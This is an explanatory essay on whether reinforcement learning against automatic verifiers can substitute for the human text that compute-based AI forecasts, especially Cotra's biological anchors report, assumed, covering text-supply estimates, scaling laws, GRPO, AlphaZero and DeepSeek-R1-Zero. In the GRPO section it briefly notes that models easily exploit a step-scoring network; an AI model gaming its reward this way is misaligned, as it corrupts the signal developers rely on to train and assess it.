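# Can reinforcement learning against automatic verifiers replace the training data that compute-based AI forecasts took for granted?

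## What did compute-based forecasts assume about training data?

A compute-anchored forecast predicts when an AI capability will arrive by estimating when the computation to train it will become affordable. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written while she worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The research organisation Epoch AI traces the general approach of using the brain and other products of biology as yardsticks for AI back to Good (1966) and Moravec (1998). Cotra worked through the arithmetic in much more detail, and researchers in AI safety and governance drew on her forecast. Its headline date now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio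 Anchors?*.

Training a model requires data as well as computation. The data can be text, games, or problems with answers. One newer way to get it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model then produces much of its own training data, which takes computation. How much this changes the forecasts depends on what they assumed about data.

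### Training, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. What the model has learned is stored in the values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in that calculation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Language models process and generate text as tokens, short chunks that average about three quarters of an English word.

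Training sets a model's parameters, which start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. The training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent. Each update improves the model very little, so training a useful model takes an enormous number of updates and a correspondingly enormous number of examples.

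Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about three times as much, or 6 FLOP, because it also involves tracing the error back through the whole calculation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

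GPT-3 got nearly all of its ability from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that actually comes next. Pre-training produces a base model, which later stages of training can refine.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and the training program makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right actions, but it does require a task, a way of scoring it, and an environment, which is the software or simulated setting where the model acts. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft largely in this way, and OpenAI Five learned the game Dota. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar had 400,000 years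 of play, OpenAI Five had 7,000, and GPT-3 had about 3,000 years of reading at human speed. None of the three could do most of what an adult can do after a few decades, so a forecast of training cost has to estimate how much experience a more capable model would need to process.

### The formula and its terms

Cotra's estimate of the computation for training a transformative model rests on one product:

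Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

The unit of experience is the subjective second. Epoch AI's summary of the report defines it as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second, which is three or four words when reading. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds in each second of real time.

F is the computation needed to run the model for one subjective second. The central estimate is 10^16 FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the human brain. The factor of ten reflects a judgement that human designs, at this stage, tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

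Cotra derives the number of parameters, P, from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed might need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, since people speak a few words a second and react in a fraction of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. At an F of 10^16 FLOP per second, the model would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate is about 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain and well over a thousand times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

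K·P^α is the number of samples, or data points, that a model with P parameters must learn from. The exponent α determines how quickly that number grows with the size of the model. If α is 1, doubling the parameters doubles the data. Cotra took 0.8 as a roughly central value, based on experiments with language models, and at that value doubling the parameters raises the data by about 74%. K is a constant multiplier, which she set to 1,700 in her worked example. With these values, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter.

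That part of the estimate soon turned out to be low. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a forum post by nostalgebraist (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that in newer experiments the number of samples grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters. He estimated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the day would need ten times more computation than the 2020 formula implied, with all of the increase coming from extra data.

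The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon, which is how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Cotra explained it by asking what counts as one data point. A language model guesses a word and gets immediate feedback on the guess. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student may spend an hour on a hard problem in a math textbook before checking the answer. In the longest case, an animal lives for years, and the only feedback to evolution is whether it reproduced.

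A long horizon differs from a noisy signal, though machine-learning researchers often call both "noise". A program learning to recognise images that is told the right answer only half the time needs more images, but it can process them in parallel. A program learning to make a pot of coffee has to take the steps in order, and it finds out whether it succeeded only at the end. Trainers can shorten the wait by rewarding intermediate steps, if they know which steps are good.

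Cotra was also less sure of H than of any other term. She thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. The case for long horizons starts from the observation that people learn new skills from far less experience than gradient descent requires. If a transformative model has to learn as efficiently as a person, training has to select for that ability, and telling which of two similar models learns better may take months or years of their experience, as it did when evolution selected among animals.

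But she also lists several ways the horizon could shrink. Human judges can reward behaviour they expect to produce good results later. Long reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. Dota supplied some evidence. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

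Real work mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what is left goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

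### How much experience the formula demands

Cotra split the range of horizons into three bands and gave a median training compute for each. Dividing each figure by F, taken as 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, gives the amount of training experience in subjective seconds.

| Horizon band | Range of H | Median H | Median training FLOP | Implied experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 10^15 seconds, or 32 million years |
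| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^18 seconds, or about 100 billion years |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 | 10^22 seconds, or about 320 trillion years |

Text could plausibly serve as the experience only in the short band, so that band is worth converting into tokens. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 100 billion subjective seconds, or about three tokens a second. At that rate, 10^15 seconds is 3 × 10^15 tokens, ten thousand times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Whether people have written anywhere near that much is an empirical question that the formula does not cover.

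The token figure is rough. The formula gives about 2 × 10^16 seconds, or 6 × 10^16 tokens, when worked forwards from the central values (6 × 10^14 samples of 32 seconds each), which is twenty times more. The two routes need not agree exactly, because the forecast combines wide probability distributions, and Epoch AI's summary puts the centre of the short band at 10^32 FLOP, between the two. All of these figures count a passage twice if the model reads it twice. Even the lowest figure is very large, and it is for the band that needs the least compute of the three.

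### Where the supply of data went

The forecast models in detail how the demand for data grows with the size of the model, how long each sample lasts, and how samples of different lengths might mix, but it has no comparable model of supply. Its formula counts only the compute needed to run the model through a sample, F × H, whether the sample is a guess at the next word or a simulated year of running a company. Text for next-word prediction already existed in 2020, but somebody would have had to build the company simulation.

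In one example from the report, Cotra estimates the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters, and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. (The printed equation has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her result follows from 3 billion.) Training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. The same equation implies about 65 billion samples, each an hour spent learning a game. The $200 million covers computing but not designing games varied enough to make that many hours instructive.

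She acknowledges the omission. She writes that her explanation of why models in 2020 were still poor at learning new skills holds "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". She puts a 10% probability on all of her estimates being too low "even given access to the requisite data and environments". For work with short horizons, such as customer service, she claims only that researchers could probably design a suitable training problem, and she grants that training some of these models might not be economically or logistically feasible.

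Cotra states her assumption about training data most plainly in the fourth and last part of the report. There she uses the probability that enough computation is affordable as a stand-in for the probability that transformative AI is possible. She adds that strict precision would require lowering it "by some amount", in case datasets and environments are not available by the time the computation is. The passage doesn't give a figure. In the interview with Filan, she again named data and environments as a reason transformative AI might arrive later than the model implied. She thought such factors outside the model mattered, but less than the uncertainty within it, since its estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

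Later in that interview, when asked what would change her mind about horizons, Cotra proposed training a model on a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*, where a good player may need an hour for one level and gets no feedback until it is solved. If training took less compute than an hour-long horizon would suggest, she would put more weight on short horizons. She said "the hardest part" would be finding a game with enough levels to train on, and she did not list computation among the obstacles.

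Forecasters had defensible reasons to focus on computation. It has a standard unit, as Epoch AI notes, while no single unit of data covers both a sentence and a simulated company. Computation had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, and several old ideas in machine learning had started to work only once researchers could run them at scale. In 2020, developers could still improve the leading language models by training them on more of the existing text, so forecasters were right to treat computation as the scarce input for the models of that time.

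Running an environment also takes computation, but the formula has no term for it. In a passage outside the main report, Cotra states the assumption that nearly all the computation in training goes into running the model and very little into running the world around it. She considers this clearly true for text, code, images and video, because storing and serving them takes almost no computation compared with running a large model. She thinks abstract mathematical environments might also take very little computation and still be rich enough to support great intelligence. She is less sure about simulated worlds with complex physics or other creatures in them. As she understood it, game engines already used about as much computation as the programs that played the games. But those programs were still far from perfect play, so she argues that larger models could go on learning in the same environments,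 and the model's share of the computation would rise. If the environment has to contain other intelligent agents, copies of the model can fill those roles. She calls all this likely but does not claim to be confident.

Environments that take little compute to run would also help with long-horizon tasks. Some decisions take a long time to show their results, but the model may only have to act at the start, after which the simulation can run without it. Cotra expected this to cut the effective horizon of such tasks substantially. It does so only if somebody has built a simulation accurate enough for its results to be reliable, which depends more on engineering and knowledge than on FLOP.

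The report includes an early sketch of training against automatic checks. Cotra suggests that models that write code could be improved by reinforcement learning on signals such as whether the program runs without errors and whether it passes unit tests (small programs that test other programs), some of which the model might write itself. She offers this, alongside ratings from human reviewers, as one example of useful work with a short horizon, and does not use it to estimate how much training material such checks could provide.

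Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and relied on the forecast in his own writing, wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, and that it probably is not. Developers also have to arrange training so that the model gets a huge number of tries at the relevant task, which he warned may be prohibitively difficult. For tasks like automating scientific work, the tries would have to resemble research closely enough for success at them to carry over. He still found the forecast useful for setting rough bounds on dates, because he expected that once computing became plentiful and something else became scarce, people would have strong incentives and several decades to deal with the new shortage. He was less confident about shorter periods, and wrote that even with ample computing,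 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and environments.

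## How close is the supply of human text to running out?

Cotra's short-horizon band implies about 3 × 10^15 tokens of training experience. In June 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public web could supply 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), about a tenth of that, even if models were trained on the good parts several times. It forecast that developers would be training on 300 trillion tokens sometime between 2026 and 2032.

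### How Epoch AI counted the text

Epoch AI's first estimate was far lower. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that good training text was about half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, and that developers could train a model on the same text more than once without much loss. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate accordingly in a revised paper with the same title.

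The new count starts from Google's index, which holds an estimated 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted for quality, because models learn very little from much of the web. In one experiment they drew on, a model performed best when trained on about 10% of the raw web text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that 10%. They concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much. At 20%, about 100 trillion tokens remain.

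The other adjustment is for repetition. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for several passes, or epochs, over the same data and estimated how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model in a single pass. They estimated that repetition could add at most the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original dataset. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes, and developers typically made between one and four. The 300 trillion tokens are therefore very roughly 100 trillion different tokens, multiplied by about three to account for repetition.

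Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future datasets in two ways and gave each equal weight. For one projection, they extended the historical growth rate of about 2.4 times a year, starting from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens. For the other, they calculated how much text a forecast of training compute would require. The combined projection reaches the size of the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

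### How much compute it takes to use the stock

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equation to this trade-off in 2022, in the work that produced DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other symbols are constants from the fit. Since a shortage of either parameters or text keeps the loss high, the best way to use more compute is to increase both together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which engineers call compute-optimal training.

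A model trained on all 300 trillion tokens at this ratio would have 15 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at 5 × 10^28, because its projections of supply and demand meet in 2028 at about 400 trillion tokens. Both are far below the 10^31 FLOP that Cotra gave as the median for the short-horizon band. At this ratio, developers would run short of public text long before they could afford that much compute.

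Developers sometimes overtrain a model, which means training it on more text than the rule recommends. A company that expects heavy use may do this with a smaller model because it costs less to run. Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 200 tokens per parameter, 10 times as many as the rule recommends. Overtraining greatly reduces the compute needed to use up the stock of text. The last column below compares each case with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

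| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | FLOP to use 300 trillion tokens | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 54 |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 11 |
| 200 (overtrained 10 times) | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 | 5 |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.5 |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a compute-optimal run would use the whole stock of human text about two and a half years after Grok 4, released in 2025, so the 2024 forecast's median of 2028 still looks reasonable. Epoch AI expected the date to be 2027 with fivefold overtraining and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining, which could be profitable according to its model of developers' costs and revenues.

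The best ratio of training tokens to parameters may also have changed. Hoffmann's rule is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many newer models are sparse. DeepSeek says that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them at a time. A commenter in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that the best ratio for a model about that sparse might be 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run over the whole stock would take about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, less than five times Grok 4's total. The ratio is only a rough guess, but if it is close, developers could exhaust the stock well before 2028 without overtraining.

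### What has happened to datasets since 2024

For about a year, published datasets grew as forecast. According to Epoch AI's table of models, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many, in April 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would have brought the largest dataset to about 86 trillion tokens.

The published figures since then are much lower. Moonshot used 16 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek used somewhat more than 32 trillion for V4 in 2026. Smaller developers used less. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, gives a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of training, chosen with Llama 3's dataset in mind. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, some of it written by other models. The one exception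 is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, listed at 150 trillion in Epoch AI's table. That figure is weak evidence, because the table includes no explanation for it and gives only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day.

It's hard to tell how much of this levelling-off comes from a shortage of text. Several of the companies with the most compute don't publish the size of their datasets, and those that do may have been short of compute. Qwen3 took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Still, 36 trillion tokens is already more than a third of the roughly 100 trillion different tokens that Epoch AI's adjustments leave, so a developer can't triple such a dataset many times with good public text. Web text is also growing too slowly to keep up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts its growth at 3% a year, while compute for pre-training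 grows fourfold a year. Under the 20-to-1 rule, four times as much compute requires twice as much text.

### How far developers can stretch the supply

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train a larger model on the same dataset. The gains are limited because, in the equation above, a larger N shrinks the term A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, the gains from larger models would level off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal training. The resulting model would match one trained with roughly 3 × 10^30 FLOP and unlimited text, which is still below the short-horizon median, and the actual run would need more compute than that.

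Text can usefully be repeated more than Epoch AI assumed, at least in small experiments. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, extra passes through the text and extra parameters both eventually made the models predict new text less well, because they fitted the training text too closely, which is called overfitting. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023 doesn't allow for this, because in it every extra pass helps at least a little. They had left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

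Kim and colleagues trained better models on the same text by making two changes. They increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero to reduce overfitting, to about 30 times its usual strength for the largest models. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each together performed as well as the ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised the factor to 5.17. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

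The ordinary method in that comparison already repeated its text as often as was useful, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition. If a factor of five held for the whole stock, 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 1,500 trillion, or half of what the short-horizon band implies. That is a very long extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3's. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the advantage persists with more text, but they describe these fits as noisy.

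Researchers have since studied how much repetition is worthwhile. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to the usual equation. They found that beyond a certain point further passes do harm, and the compute is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' result. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, included the price of data. His equation agrees with Chinchilla's when data is free, and favours smaller datasets and more passes as data becomes more expensive. Compute can therefore substitute for some missing text, but each further pass replaces less of it.

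Developers can also have a model rewrite existing web pages in a clearer or more structured form. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes one earlier experiment where rewriting made pre-training about three times faster, and another where a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times faster. Faster learning doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of human text a model needs by the same factor, so we can't simply multiply the estimated stock of text by these speedups. Rewriting also requires human pages to start from, and training on unchecked text that models produce without a human source has had mixed results.

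Private text is plentiful, but using it would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion (10^15) tokens, and messaging apps about the same. Adding both to a high estimate for the public web gives about 3 quadrillion, as much as the short-horizon band implies, though this counts text of every quality. The researchers calculate that using private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

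Images and video add less than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues counted 30 tokens for each image or second of video, which gave a supply of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They concluded that this would not prevent a shortage. Developers also may not want images to dominate training. In experiments for the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), models trained on the same total number of tokens did better with a modest share of images from early in training than with a large share added late.

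Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Has a shortage of text already slowed pre-training?

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to something other than a shortage of text, though a shortage is also a possible explanation.

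Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training, the stages after pre-training, had become a better use of money. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of 10 without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. The factor of 10 is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

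OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, with competitors pressing it to release something soon. Epoch also thinks OpenAI didn't have enough high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. Epoch mentions a shortage of pre-training data only as something that might hold back later models.

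GPT-4.5 is harder to interpret. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI was disappointed because the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. But a model can disappoint commercially and still improve as much as its compute would predict. The blogger tymchow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested whether GPT-4.5 did, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. He plotted their benchmark scores against their pre-training compute and extended the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

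The amount of text that such a run needs also makes it unlikely that OpenAI simply ran out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A run with ten times that compute would need about 26 trillion tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, and Alibaba had collected more than that for Qwen3.

Quality could become a problem sooner than quantity, because developers can use the best text first and may gain little from the rest. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, judges in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on both are "already somewhat reducing the gains to scaling pre-training". The paper discusses this only briefly and does not measure the effect. The claim is plausible, since the largest published datasets stopped growing in 2025 while frontier compute kept increasing, but only the leading companies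 can check it against their own datasets. Forethought adds that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more internet text, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

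## How does a verifier turn compute into training data?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on a verifier, a program that checks the model's attempts. Nobody has to write a good solution for the model to imitate, so a developer with suitable tasks can get more training material by running the model longer.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model can reason in any way, as long as it puts its final answer in a box, a notation from mathematical typesetting. A short program finds the box, and the reward is 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 if it doesn't. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. A function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, for instance, should return 55 for the tenth.

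Lambert was in the group that coined the name RLVR in 2024. They had planned to say "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but many tasks have no single right answer to compare with. Two very different programs, for example, can pass the same tests. For the same reason, *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a question paired with a verifier rather than an answer. Checking can also be much easier than solving. *RESYN* gives the example of Sudoku, where a grid may be hard to fill in but is simple to check.

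### One step of training

Developers use several algorithms for RLVR, and many of them resemble group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step works like this:

1. The training program draws a task from its collection.
2. The model attempts the task several times, for example 16. It chooses each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
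3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The program changes the parameters slightly, making the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The updated model then attempts the next task. In practice, each step covers dozens of tasks at once.

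For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary within the group. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The 4 passes together get as much weight as the 12 failures, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

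| Passes out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success on a hard task gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure on an easy task gets a large negative one. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the 16 attempts, although the developer has paid to run them. The paper's recommended training recipe leaves such groups out of the update.

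This seriously limits training on tasks that are far too hard for the model. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of passing at least once in a group of 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

Subtracting the average matters more than dividing by the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of the whole batch of tasks, and not dividing at all worked about equally well. Older methods also compared each reward with an expected value, but they got it from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek designed GRPO to avoid training that network.

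In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a solution takes a pointless detour and still reaches the right answer, the update makes the detour more likely too. Training works anyway because useful steps turn up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and over many attempts the difference adds up. The DeepSeekMath team also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. DeepSeek later decided against this for larger training runs because it's hard to define a step, hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and easy for a model to exploit the network that does the scoring.

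The full algorithm has two safeguards against changing the model too quickly. It tracks how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote the attempt, and once the change passes a set limit, it stops pushing the probability further in that direction. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

### Keeping only the successes

A simpler method, called filtering or rejection sampling, is to discard the attempts that fail and train on the rest as ordinary text. An early example is STaR (short for "self-taught reasoner"), introduced in 2022.

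If 4 of 16 solutions pass, filtering trains on those 4 and ignores the other 12. This is equivalent to setting the advantage in the formula to 1 for every pass and 0 for every failure, so the two methods are closely related. Lambert describes STaR as effectively an approximation of standard reinforcement learning.

The main difference between GRPO and filtering is that GRPO also trains on failed attempts, making their tokens less likely. When all 16 attempts at an easy task pass, GRPO doesn't change the model, while filtering trains on all 16 and reinforces what the model already does. GRPO also collects new attempts as the model changes, whereas developers who use filtering often generate a large batch with one version of the model and train on it for some time.

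Filtering has the practical benefit of producing a dataset that a developer can store, edit for style, and use to train other models.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how far a program can get when tasks and verdicts on them take almost no effort to produce. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reports that AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level and beat a world-champion program in each game.

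AlphaZero used a different algorithm from GRPO, but it also learned from its own attempts, playing only against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used those estimates to explore continuations and pick a move. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner, and training moved the network's estimates closer to the result and to the moves the search had favoured. AlphaZero then played more games with the improved network. For chess, this took about 44 million games and nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025).

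The rules of the game gave AlphaZero unlimited new positions and a verifier that made no mistakes. Playing against itself also kept the difficulty about right, because its opponent was always equally strong. Neither side won every time, so the results stayed informative as the program improved. Training could start from a network with random parameters because even two players who move at random sometimes finish a game with a winner.

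AlphaZero's skill was narrow, though. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models were harder to train in this way because nobody has a rulebook that generates useful problems and checks the answers. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent language model to rely on this kind of training, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes two main models. R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to RLVR, while R1 also had several other stages of training.

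R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek had pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually train a base model on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

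The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. When every attempt in a group uses the markers, the second part adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average, leaving only differences in correctness.

The paper lists these questions with automatic checks:

- 26,000 maths problems, from regional contests to international olympiads, with a number, expression or equation as the answer
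- 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, checked by running tests
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic questions and puzzles, some of which programs generated

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for 512 attempts in total. Over 10,400 steps, that is about 5.3 million attempts, in 333,000 groups of 16. With 80,000 to 90,000 questions, the model would have gone through the whole collection about four times. The paper gives 1.6 times, but that would require about 208,000 questions, more than it lists. Training took 101,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Khatri and colleagues put the compute used at 3.75% of that for pre-training.

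On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (Early reports, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the final figure as 71.0%.) When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts at each problem, the score was 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, another collection of competition problems, the pass rate rose from about 55% to 90%.

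The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not given the model any examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the updates made it more frequent because attempts that included it passed more often. The model had probably picked up some of it in pre-training, since the text contained a lot of maths and code, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

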